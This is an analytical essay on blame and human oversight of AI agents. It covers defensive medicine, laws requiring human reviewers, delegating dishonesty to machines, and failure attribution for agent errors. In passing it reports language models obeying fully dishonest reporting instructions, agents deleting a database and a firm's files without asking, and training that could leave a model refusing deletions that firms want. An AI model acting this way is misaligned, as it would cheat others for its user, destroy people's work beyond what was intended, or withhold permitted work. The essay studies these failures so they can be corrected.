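Doctors are a well-known example of people who change their work to avoid blame. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties that attract many lawsuits, and 93% said they practised defensive medicine, meaning they made medical choices partly to reduce the risk of being sued. They most often reported ordering extra tests or referring patients to other doctors. 42% also said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up risky procedures or avoiding certain patients.

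The survey was not about AI, and it relied on doctors' reports of their own motives during a period of rising insurance costs. It still shows that self-protection and care can be hard to tell apart, since even an unnecessary scan occasionally finds something. Likewise, a supervisor who double-checks an AI's every output to protect themselves from blame might catch real mistakes, but would also spend time on outputs that didn't need checking.

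People may also defend themselves against blame by deferring to the AI. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) point out that a doctor or judge may treat an algorithm's recommendation as the default and fear the consequences of departing from it and being wrong. In their mathematical model, people follow the recommendation more than the information in it justifies, because they also want to avoid those consequences. One remedy the paper discusses is to have the algorithm withhold its recommendation in some cases.

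This is a model, not an observation of real doctors. But the fear is reasonable, since the mock jurors described earlier gave no extra leniency to doctors who rejected an AI's unusual advice.

### Rules that require a human overseer

Many governments require a person to oversee automated decisions to reduce the risk of bad ones. ECGI, a research network on corporate governance, gives two examples. In Canada, a human must make the final decision when federal agencies use automation for high-impact decisions. Washington State's law on facial recognition requires a reviewer with "the authority to alter the decision under review".

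Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and found two problems. First, people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require, because they are poor at telling when an algorithm is wrong. Second, if the overseer offers little protection but the public believes otherwise, the rule helps an agency adopt a faulty algorithm that it might not have dared to use without an overseer. The agency and its supplier can then blame the overseer when something goes wrong. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the overseer's position after an accident, whereas Green worries that the rule creates that position in advance.

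Green would put the duty on institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that its form of human oversight works. It could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved both the justification and the evidence.

Walter (2023), writing about the EU's AI Act, argues that human overseers should be used only where they are proven to prevent harm, and cites an online experiment in which participants could not identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. Hardoon (2026), in *The ‘human exception’ in AI governance*, objects that regulators examine AI systems closely but assume that the people overseeing them are reliable, and argues that both should be held to the same standards.

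Prospect's *Human oversight is crucial for automated decision making* opposed a British government plan to scrap Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. It warned that without human oversight, biased data in an immigration algorithm meant to identify people who might be a threat could reinforce itself and increase racial profiling.

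Most of the evidence against human overseers comes from measuring how accurately they correct an algorithm across many cases. But a right to human review also lets people the system has refused present facts it never had, and a reviewer who is poor at spotting errors unaided might still recognise one that an applicant explains. Abolishing the reviewer also would not create the institutional checks that Green wants.

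Green and the defenders both accept human oversight where evidence supports it, but they differ over what to do when that evidence is missing. Green would hold back the algorithm. If a government has already decided to use it, however, the choice may be between a weak reviewer and none. In that case the weak reviewer seems better, provided the government does not treat the reviewer as proof that the algorithm is safe.

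### Getting the benefit without giving the order

The prospect of blame can also affect what supervisors ask for. A person who wants an AI to do something dishonest may prefer an instruction that doesn't mention the dishonesty.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a die-rolling task in which participants earned more money for reporting higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. Some reported their own rolls, while others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways: writing explicit rules, such as what to report when the die showed a one; choosing more or less honest reports for it to learn from; or setting a broad goal on a scale from accuracy to profit.

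| How participants reported the rolls | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| Through a machine, with explicit rules | about 75% |
| Through a machine, with training examples | between the rates for rules and goals |
| Through a machine, with a broad goal | 12–16% |

According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, people cheated more when they delegated to a machine, whether delegating was optional or required.

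Someone who writes a rule for the machine has to spell out the lie, for example by telling it to report six when the die shows one. Moving a dial towards profit earns the same money without the person having to say how. Participants who instructed language models in ordinary words could also be vague. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) reports that one told the machine to do what it thought was right and then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

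Giving a machine vague instructions can also protect people from others' blame, because it leaves their intentions uncertain and lets them claim they didn't foresee what the machine would do. In the bank-hacking experiments, Brown received much less blame when he asked only for money than when he ordered the hacking. Someone who secretly hoped for the hacking would therefore have been blamed less if he didn't mention it.

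However, Köbis and colleagues did not measure blame, and their participants faced no punishment. The wish to keep a good opinion of oneself may explain the results better than fear of how others would react. Some participants may also have thought that cheating was allowed, because the researchers had given them a control with profit at one end. That would make the broad goal look more tempting than it is at work, where few employers label an option that way.

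According to the same Max Planck Society summary, language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed fully dishonest instructions more often than people did. Newer models might refuse more often. A human assistant who receives a dishonest hint can ask what the boss means, which forces the boss to either give the order explicitly or drop it. An AI agent that asked the same question would remove much of the advantage of being vague.

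### Does delegating to a machine reduce punishment?

Delegating a task helps people avoid blame only if others blame them less for it. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested this in *Hiding Behind Machines* with 149 participants at a German university. Each person solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine a stranger's payment. For one group the delegate was another participant, and for the other it was an algorithm that made errors at the same rate as the people in the room.

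The strangers could then raise or lower the delegator's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4. They stated in advance how they would adjust it for each choice and result. On average they raised the delegator's pay even after a failure, so "less punishment" here means a larger reward.

| Delegate available | Result | Reward for using own answers | Reward for delegating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
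| Person | Failure | 7.3 | 8.3 | +1.0 |
| Algorithm | Failure | 8.5 | 13.0 | +4.4 |
| Person | Success | 20.3 | 20.9 | +0.7 |
| Algorithm | Success | 23.8 | 27.0 | +3.2 |

Only the 4.4-unit (44-cent) difference was statistically significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid some punishment by delegating to a machine but not by delegating to a person.

The data support this less firmly than the conclusion suggests. The researchers tested each group separately and did not test whether 4.4 was significantly larger than 1.0. Their published averages and p-values imply that it was not (p is about 0.2). People who delegated to the algorithm also earned 3.2 units more after a success, nearly as much as after a failure. Participants may therefore have slightly approved of using the algorithm whatever the outcome, rather than excusing a failure.

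The delegators did not exploit the leniency. In the algorithm group 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. In both groups, people who expected to have made more mistakes themselves were more likely to delegate, which suggests they were trying to get the stranger paid.

*Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) reports a later experiment in which participants held selfish people more responsible if they had followed an AI's advice rather than a human's, but did not punish them differently. Nyilasy and colleagues found a similar increase in responsibility for people with an AI teammate. An adviser leaves the decision to the person, whereas Feier's algorithm did the work itself, so using AI may excuse people only if they hand over the whole task.

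### Workers who answer for the machine

The people in these experiments chose whether to delegate, but many workers can't choose because their employer has already given the decision to a machine. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI or other automated decision systems: six doctors, five people in banking and lending, and five who worked with systems for scheduling, hiring or allocating resources.

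The doctors still made the final decision and mainly wanted to know when the system was likely to be wrong. One radiologist wanted it to warn users when a scan's quality or the patient's data might limit its performance.

In the banks, a system approved or rejected loans, and the staff had to explain the result to customers. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one of them said. Another had seen two friends in very similar situations apply. The system approved one and refused the other, and the employee could only apologize. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that they thought the system had judged too harshly, because medical insurance problems or natural disasters had caused them. They had few ways to add this information or change the result.

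Those bankers' experience supports both sides of the argument about oversight. They noticed relevant facts that the system had missed, as defenders of human review would hope. But having to face the customer did not improve the decision, because the bank had not told them the reasons for it or let them correct it.

Among the remaining five, following the system was the default, and people had to justify departing from it. "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team," said a recruiting director. McLaughlin and Spiess include a similar penalty in their model. At a chain restaurant or shop, someone came in to check that the crew was obeying the scheduling system. The crew obeyed for a while and then went back to doing what they preferred, so this kind of supervision led to neither careful checking nor lasting deference.

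Lee and colleagues call the bankers' position "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which a worker is still accountable for a decision the AI now makes. Their sample was small, and the type of system varied with the type of job, so the bankers' frustration may come partly from banking itself. They also did not measure how carefully anyone worked.

SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a study by Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, who spent several years studying workers in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. They too found people defending AI decisions they had not made. Having to justify the decisions often pushed these workers to go along with the AI, unless they could keep learning from the people who heard their explanations.

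### One name on the form

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked their panel of AI experts whether they agreed that "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." According to SmarterArticles, 72% of the 29 who responded agreed or strongly agreed, 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 10% were neutral.

Most of those in the majority feared that calling agents autonomous would let companies escape blame. Amit Shah, who runs Instalily.ai, called it "blame laundering with better vocabulary". Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University disagreed strongly, saying that such governance does not necessarily fail. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought treating agents as autonomous could be fine when little is at stake.

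The article that accompanied the survey recommends both naming an accountable human for every decision and governing the whole system, including the developers, the company that deploys it and the people who decide what it is for. SmarterArticles describes a tension between the two, because a company can write down one name far more easily than it can share responsibility among all those parties. The survey collected opinions, so it offers no evidence that a named person supervises better. The experiments and interviews give some idea of when one would.

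A named person needs authority over the decision, including the right to disagree with the AI without having to give a special justification each time. In Ruth's office, Tom can change the agent's permissions and Ana cannot, so making Ana accountable for what the agent is able to delete would do little good. People who must keep correcting faults they have no authority to fix may also suffer. An essay on AIhub describes this as a form of moral injury, the harm of having to take part in wrongs one cannot prevent.

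People supervising AI also need information that could reveal a mistake, like the gauge readings Skitka's students had. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes how an agent's actions can drift from what the user asked for because the agent chooses for itself how to reach the goal. Users can reconstruct its actions afterwards, watch them as they happen or steer the agent as it works. For Ana, a "Proceed with clean-up?" prompt would be almost useless. A list of the folders the agent was about to delete, with the date each was last opened, would let her notice the finished surveys.

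Time to intervene is harder to provide. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) takes an old engineering principle, that a controller who responds too slowly loses control, and applies it to agents that act faster than people can follow. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds. No threat of blame could have made a human supervisor fast enough to stop it, so the designers of such a system have to build in time, either by making the agent wait before any step it cannot undo or by keeping deleted files for a month.

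The last requirement is the power to stop the system, which depends on the employer as much as on the software. Supervisors who halt an agent will sometimes delay work needlessly. If they face worse consequences for that than for letting a bad action through, the threat of blame will encourage them to approve the agent's actions. Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents covers much of this by defining meaningful human control as a combination of understanding, the capacity to intervene and a traceable record (Software Architecture Gathering's *Accountability, Agency, and the Humans Left Holding the Liability* (2026)).

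No one in Ruth's firm meets all of these conditions for every part of the job. Tom could answer for the permissions, and Ana could answer for the wording of her requests and any list of deletions she approved. Neither could answer for the deployer's decision to ship with the confirmation step switched off, at least until someone told them the step existed.

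## What does blame do to the feedback used to correct AI?

People who blame an AI system for a failure may give it a bad rating, complain to the company that sells it or change its settings. Each response can lead to a correction, but it usually corrects only one party's mistake. A developer can use ratings to train the model, which changes how it behaves for every customer. A deployer can use a bug report to repair its software. A configurer can rewrite the system prompt or withdraw a permission, as one woman did after her AI companion altered files on her computer. An employer can teach users to write clearer requests.

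If Ana gave the agent a bad rating for deleting the surveys, the developer might eventually train the model to delete less readily. But the permission Tom granted would still be in place, and the deployer's confirmation step would still be off. With enough ratings like hers, the model might also start refusing deletions at firms that want them.

### Sorting failures before correcting them

Some companies try to establish the cause of a failure before they train on it. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Meituan does this for an AI agent that handles customer service for food deliveries. A separate AI model inspects the agent's conversations, and an independent reviewer checks its findings. A customer's dissatisfaction can draw attention to a conversation, but it is not enough to establish that the agent failed. Meituan then chooses a repair to suit the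 cause.

| Cause of the failure | Repair |
|---|---|
| The model made a bad decision | Train the model on a corrected decision |
| The prompt or business policy was wrong or unclear | Rewrite it |
| A tool or the surrounding software malfunctioned | Repair the software |
| The inspection was mistaken | Discard the verdict and adjust the inspection |
| The infrastructure failed, for example through a timeout | Restore the service |

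Only failures caused by the model become training data, because otherwise the company could teach the model to work around a broken tool. Where possible, investigators replay the failure, changing the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time. If they cannot isolate the cause, they can record it as unknown.

Over five rounds of training, confirmed failures fell from 6.42% of test conversations to 1.97%. The researchers compared training methods but did not test training without the sorting, so it is unclear how much the sorting contributed. Their list has no entry for customers' mistakes. That makes sense for a delivery company, which can't train its customers, but Ruth can train Ana.

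The best repair is sometimes a change to something that wasn't at fault. A developer could train a model to ask before deleting anything, which would protect firms whose staff configure it carelessly. Tom could contain a reckless model by withdrawing a permission. But people who know the cause can choose such a repair deliberately and check that it covers the original fault.

### Which step caused the failure?

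Even when the model is at fault, a bad rating doesn't show which of its actions needs correcting. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which earlier step caused a later result.

*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that assumes at step 5, without checking, that a setting is 40. The agent uses that number in a calculation at step 12 and presents the wrong result at step 20. The user then objects that the configuration specifies 42. The user is objecting to the result they saw at step 20, but the agent made its mistake at step 5.

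In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a bad rating for the whole task would make every one of these steps less likely, along with any harmless steps in between. Over many tasks, the harmless steps also appear in successes, so their penalties and rewards tend to cancel out. Averaging does not help in the same way if users regularly blame the model for faults it didn't cause, because those errors all push the training in the same direction.

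### A hundred failures

Suppose an AI agent fails 100 times. The model is at fault in 50 cases, the configuration in 30 and the user in 20. Users can't tell which was at fault. They blame the AI in 60% of each group of cases and give it a bad rating only when they blame it.

The developer would receive 30 bad ratings for the model's faults, 18 for faults in the configuration and 12 for users' own mistakes. Half of the 60 bad ratings would therefore be for faults that weren't the model's, and another 20 faults that were the model's would receive no bad rating. The table shows this case and two variations that change only how often users blame the AI.

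| When users blame the AI | Ratings for model faults | For configuration faults | For user faults | Total | Share that concern the model | Model faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of every kind | 30 | 18 | 12 | 60 | 50% | 20 |
| 90% of every kind | 45 | 27 | 18 | 90 | 50% | 5 |
| 80% of model faults, 40% of the rest | 40 | 12 | 8 | 60 | 67% | 10 |

When users blame the AI more often, the developer misses fewer of the model's faults, but half the bad ratings still concern something else. That share falls only when users get better at telling the model's faults from other faults. Users do this in the last row, but the number of bad ratings is still 60, so a developer who only counted them would not notice the difference.

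These numbers are invented, and each failure has a single cause, unlike the one in Ruth's office. Developers also have other sources of feedback, such as paid reviewers who compare a model's answers. These reviewers aren't upset about lost files, but if they see only the conversation, they know no more about the settings than Ana did.

### Ratings as messages

A developer may also misread what a rating means. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, compared two ways of learning from feedback. One learner tries to collect the most reward over time. The other treats each reward as evidence of what the teacher wants, and favours the behaviours that would best explain the feedback so far.

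The difference matters when a task has several steps. Suppose an owner wants a dog to follow a path into the house and gives it a biscuit for every step forward. A dog that takes the biscuits as a message will learn to go inside, but one that only wants biscuits does better by walking back and forth, because stepping back loses it nothing and lets it earn another biscuit for stepping forward again. To stop this, the owner would have to reward the dog only for entering the house, or punish the steps back enough to cancel the gain.

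In three sets of experiments, people taught virtual dogs and both kinds of learning algorithms. They strongly tended to use rewards as messages, even though a learner that collects rewards could exploit the resulting patterns.

People also use rewards to say what should happen next. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people teaching a simulated robot did this even though its learning method treated each reward as a judgement of a past action. When the researchers let the robot take guidance as well, it learned significantly better on several measures. In related work on how people want to teach robots, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal found that people's feedback tended to be positive.

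People may expect a punishment to work even if it only communicates disapproval. In experiments by Sarin, Ho and colleagues, in *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?*, participants expected such a punishment to be as effective as one that left the recipient worse off. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply is also a punishment that only communicates disapproval.

None of these experiments involved language models, but ratings of language models could go wrong in the same way. Ana might press thumbs-down to say that the software should have asked her first. If the developer treated her rating as a score for the agent's last message, training might change how the agent announces deletions without changing whether it makes them. A separate box for what should have happened would let her complain that she wasn't asked without marking down the reply.

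### Can software find the cause?

Software that reads an agent's records might be able to find what went wrong when users can't. Researchers call this automatic failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for it called Who&When, built from 184 failures by systems in which several AI agents work together. The correct answer for each failure is its "decisive error", the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have led to success.

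Even experts found it hard to identify which agent and which step caused a failure. Three of them spent a total of 84 hours labelling the failures, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers. The researchers then gave the records to the language model GPT-4o. When it read the whole record at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases. It found the exact step more often when it read one step at a time, but still in only 14.2% of cases.

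Newer models and methods do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply asked several recent models to attribute failures. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a model map how each step used information from earlier ones and then choose the decisive error. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to recognise the failing step from a language model's internal activity.

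| Researchers | Test | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, shorter records | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, longer records | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |
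| Jin and colleagues | Who&When Pro | – | 91.4% |
| Jin and colleagues | TraceElephant | – | 27–36% |

The results depend heavily on the test. Who&When Pro uses failures created by planting errors, which may be easier to find than errors that arise naturally. Jin and colleagues also trained their network on other failures from the same test. On TraceElephant, whose failures arose naturally, their method found the exact step in about a third of cases.

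In June, *FALAT* (2026) argued that stronger models alone would not solve the problem. Its method found the exact step in 46.0% of the shorter Who&When records and 29.1% of the longer ones. Zheng and colleagues have since reported higher scores on both for Claude Opus 5 without any special method, although their percentages imply that they tested it on only 63 shorter and 28 longer records.

Finding what caused a failure is hard even when starting from a user's complaint. SIRCA works backwards from the complaint through the record. On 50 failures from work on telecommunications networks, it found at least one true cause in 47% of cases, but only about a fifth of the steps it flagged were true causes.

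Software seems more reliable at finding patterns across many failures than at diagnosing individual ones. In one system that Zhang and colleagues studied, all three methods identified the agent that caused the most failures, even though they were often wrong about individual cases. That could be enough for a developer to decide what to repair first. There is also some evidence that better diagnoses lead to better repairs. When Deng and colleagues fed their diagnoses into a program that turns an agent's past work into reusable instructions, accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points.

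### Who can be at fault in these tests?

In Who&When, the correct answer is always a step taken by one of the AI agents. Tom decided to allow deletions before the agent started work, so his decision could never be the answer. This omission matters because configuration and design cause many failures. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a study of more than 1,600 records found that poor system design and coordination did as much harm as the mistakes of individual models.

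Researchers also disagree about what makes a step decisive. Suppose one agent makes up a fact, and a second agent whose job is to check facts misses it. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the first agent made the decisive error, because correcting it would have prevented the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced TraceElephant, would instead place the decisive error with the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the checker missed the made-up fact.

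Chen and colleagues' rule resembles the Path Model's idea that blame depends on an obligation to prevent harm. Applying it to human supervisors could be unfair. If Ana had approved a vague request to proceed, the rule would move the fault from the agent to her, even if she could not have spotted the mistake. Deciding where a failure began therefore depends partly on judging what each party should have done, which better software cannot settle by itself.

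### Complaints as clues

Killoran and Park, who want institutions to treat public blame as a diagnostic signal, sort complaints about AI into three kinds.

| Kind of complaint | Example | What it suggests | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "something must be wrong inside the algorithm" | People cannot see how the system works | Explain the system better |
| Diminished control | "I was ignored" | The system has taken too much authority from people | Restore human oversight |
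| Condemnation | "the system put lives at risk" | The system has broken a moral or safety norm | Change its design or training and the rules for its use |

Their main example is a lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth. Families of patients who had died alleged that an algorithm denied care the patients' doctors had approved. They also alleged that the company knew 90% of the algorithm's decisions were wrong and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made every coverage decision.

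A patient in that position could make all three complaints about a single denial: they didn't know how the algorithm worked, had no way to change its decision and thought the denial was wrong. The complaints would describe the patient's experience, but an investigator would still have to find out whether the fault lay in the model, the insurer's use of it or the human reviewers. If the allegation about appeals is correct, most patients also never complained to the insurer in a form it had to answer.

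Complaints about diminished control are probably the most reliable of the three, because people usually know whether they could intervene. The bank employees who had to explain automated loan decisions, for example, knew whether they could. But even these complaints can miss the cause. Ana could say that the agent gave her no chance to stop it, but she couldn't say that the deployer had switched off the option to do so.

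People's condemnation is harder to interpret because it depends on what they can see. Lima and colleagues' worry about misleading explanations applies here too, since people cannot condemn discrimination that the AI hides. Killoran and Park accept that when a system is opaque, people are more likely to blame a visible target such as the AI than the institutions behind it.

People also blame an AI more when it seems more autonomous or humanlike. In the bank-hacking experiments, the AI got extra blame when it chose its own method, which is useful information about where the decision was made. In Joo's vaccine story, the AI got extra blame when it had a human name and hobbies. That blame isn't useful in the same way, and a company that redesigned its model in response would be correcting the wrong thing.

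The example of 100 failures shows how this could distort training. Suppose users blame the AI for 90% of configuration faults because they can't see the settings, but for only 50% of the model's faults because they often suspect their own prompts. If they also blame it for 40% of their own mistakes, they would again give 60 bad ratings, but only 25 would be for the model's own faults. Collecting thousands more ratings would not correct the imbalance.

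Killoran and Park's categories therefore seem more useful for deciding what to investigate than what to repair. Researchers could test the categories on failures whose causes they had already established by replay. People who didn't know the causes would sort the complaints, and the researchers would then check whether each kind of complaint predicted a particular kind of fault.

### What a failure report should record

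A report of only the AI's output is often not enough to identify what caused a failure. Chen and colleagues estimate that investigators could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in the Who&When dataset from the agents' outputs alone. In their own test, software with the full record found the exact step responsible for the failure in 30% of cases, compared with 17% without the agents' inputs and the system description. Letting the software rerun the system helped less, raising the best result from 30% to 33%.

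Chen and colleagues record the task, the prompts, the available tools, and each step's input and output. Meituan's investigators also check recent changes to the prompts and tools, but they don't assume a change caused a failure just because it came first. An investigator judging people as well as software would also need to know who chose each setting and what the user could see and stop. The table applies these requirements to Ruth's case.

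| What to record | What it could show about the deleted surveys |
|---|---|
| The user's request and what the user expected | Whether Ana meant old drafts or everything in the folder |
| The model version, system prompt and tools | Whether anyone had told the agent to keep finished work |
| Permissions and defaults, with who set them and when | That Tom allowed deletion and the deployer left confirmation off |
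| Recent changes to the model or settings | Whether the agent had handled similar requests safely before an update |
| Each step's input, output and tool results | What the agent knew about the files before deleting them |
| What the user could see and stop | That Ana had no chance to refuse |
| The harm and any recovery | That the firm lost four years of surveys and had no backup |

Ana could supply only a little of this, and a long form would discourage people who already have reasons not to report a failure. The software should attach the technical records automatically, with safeguards for clients' private information. Ana would then need to write only what she asked for, what she expected and what happened.

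Ana could also say whom she blamed, but in a separate field from the cause. Meituan already withholds earlier quality scores from the models that judge its agent's conversations, so that those scores cannot influence the verdict. Investigators could similarly consult Ana's opinion for clues only after examining the records.

The cause field should allow several answers, including "unknown". For the deleted surveys, an investigator might enter Ana's vague request, Tom's permission, the missing confirmation step and the agent's failure to ask. Each would need its own fix, and only the last would be a reason to retrain the model.
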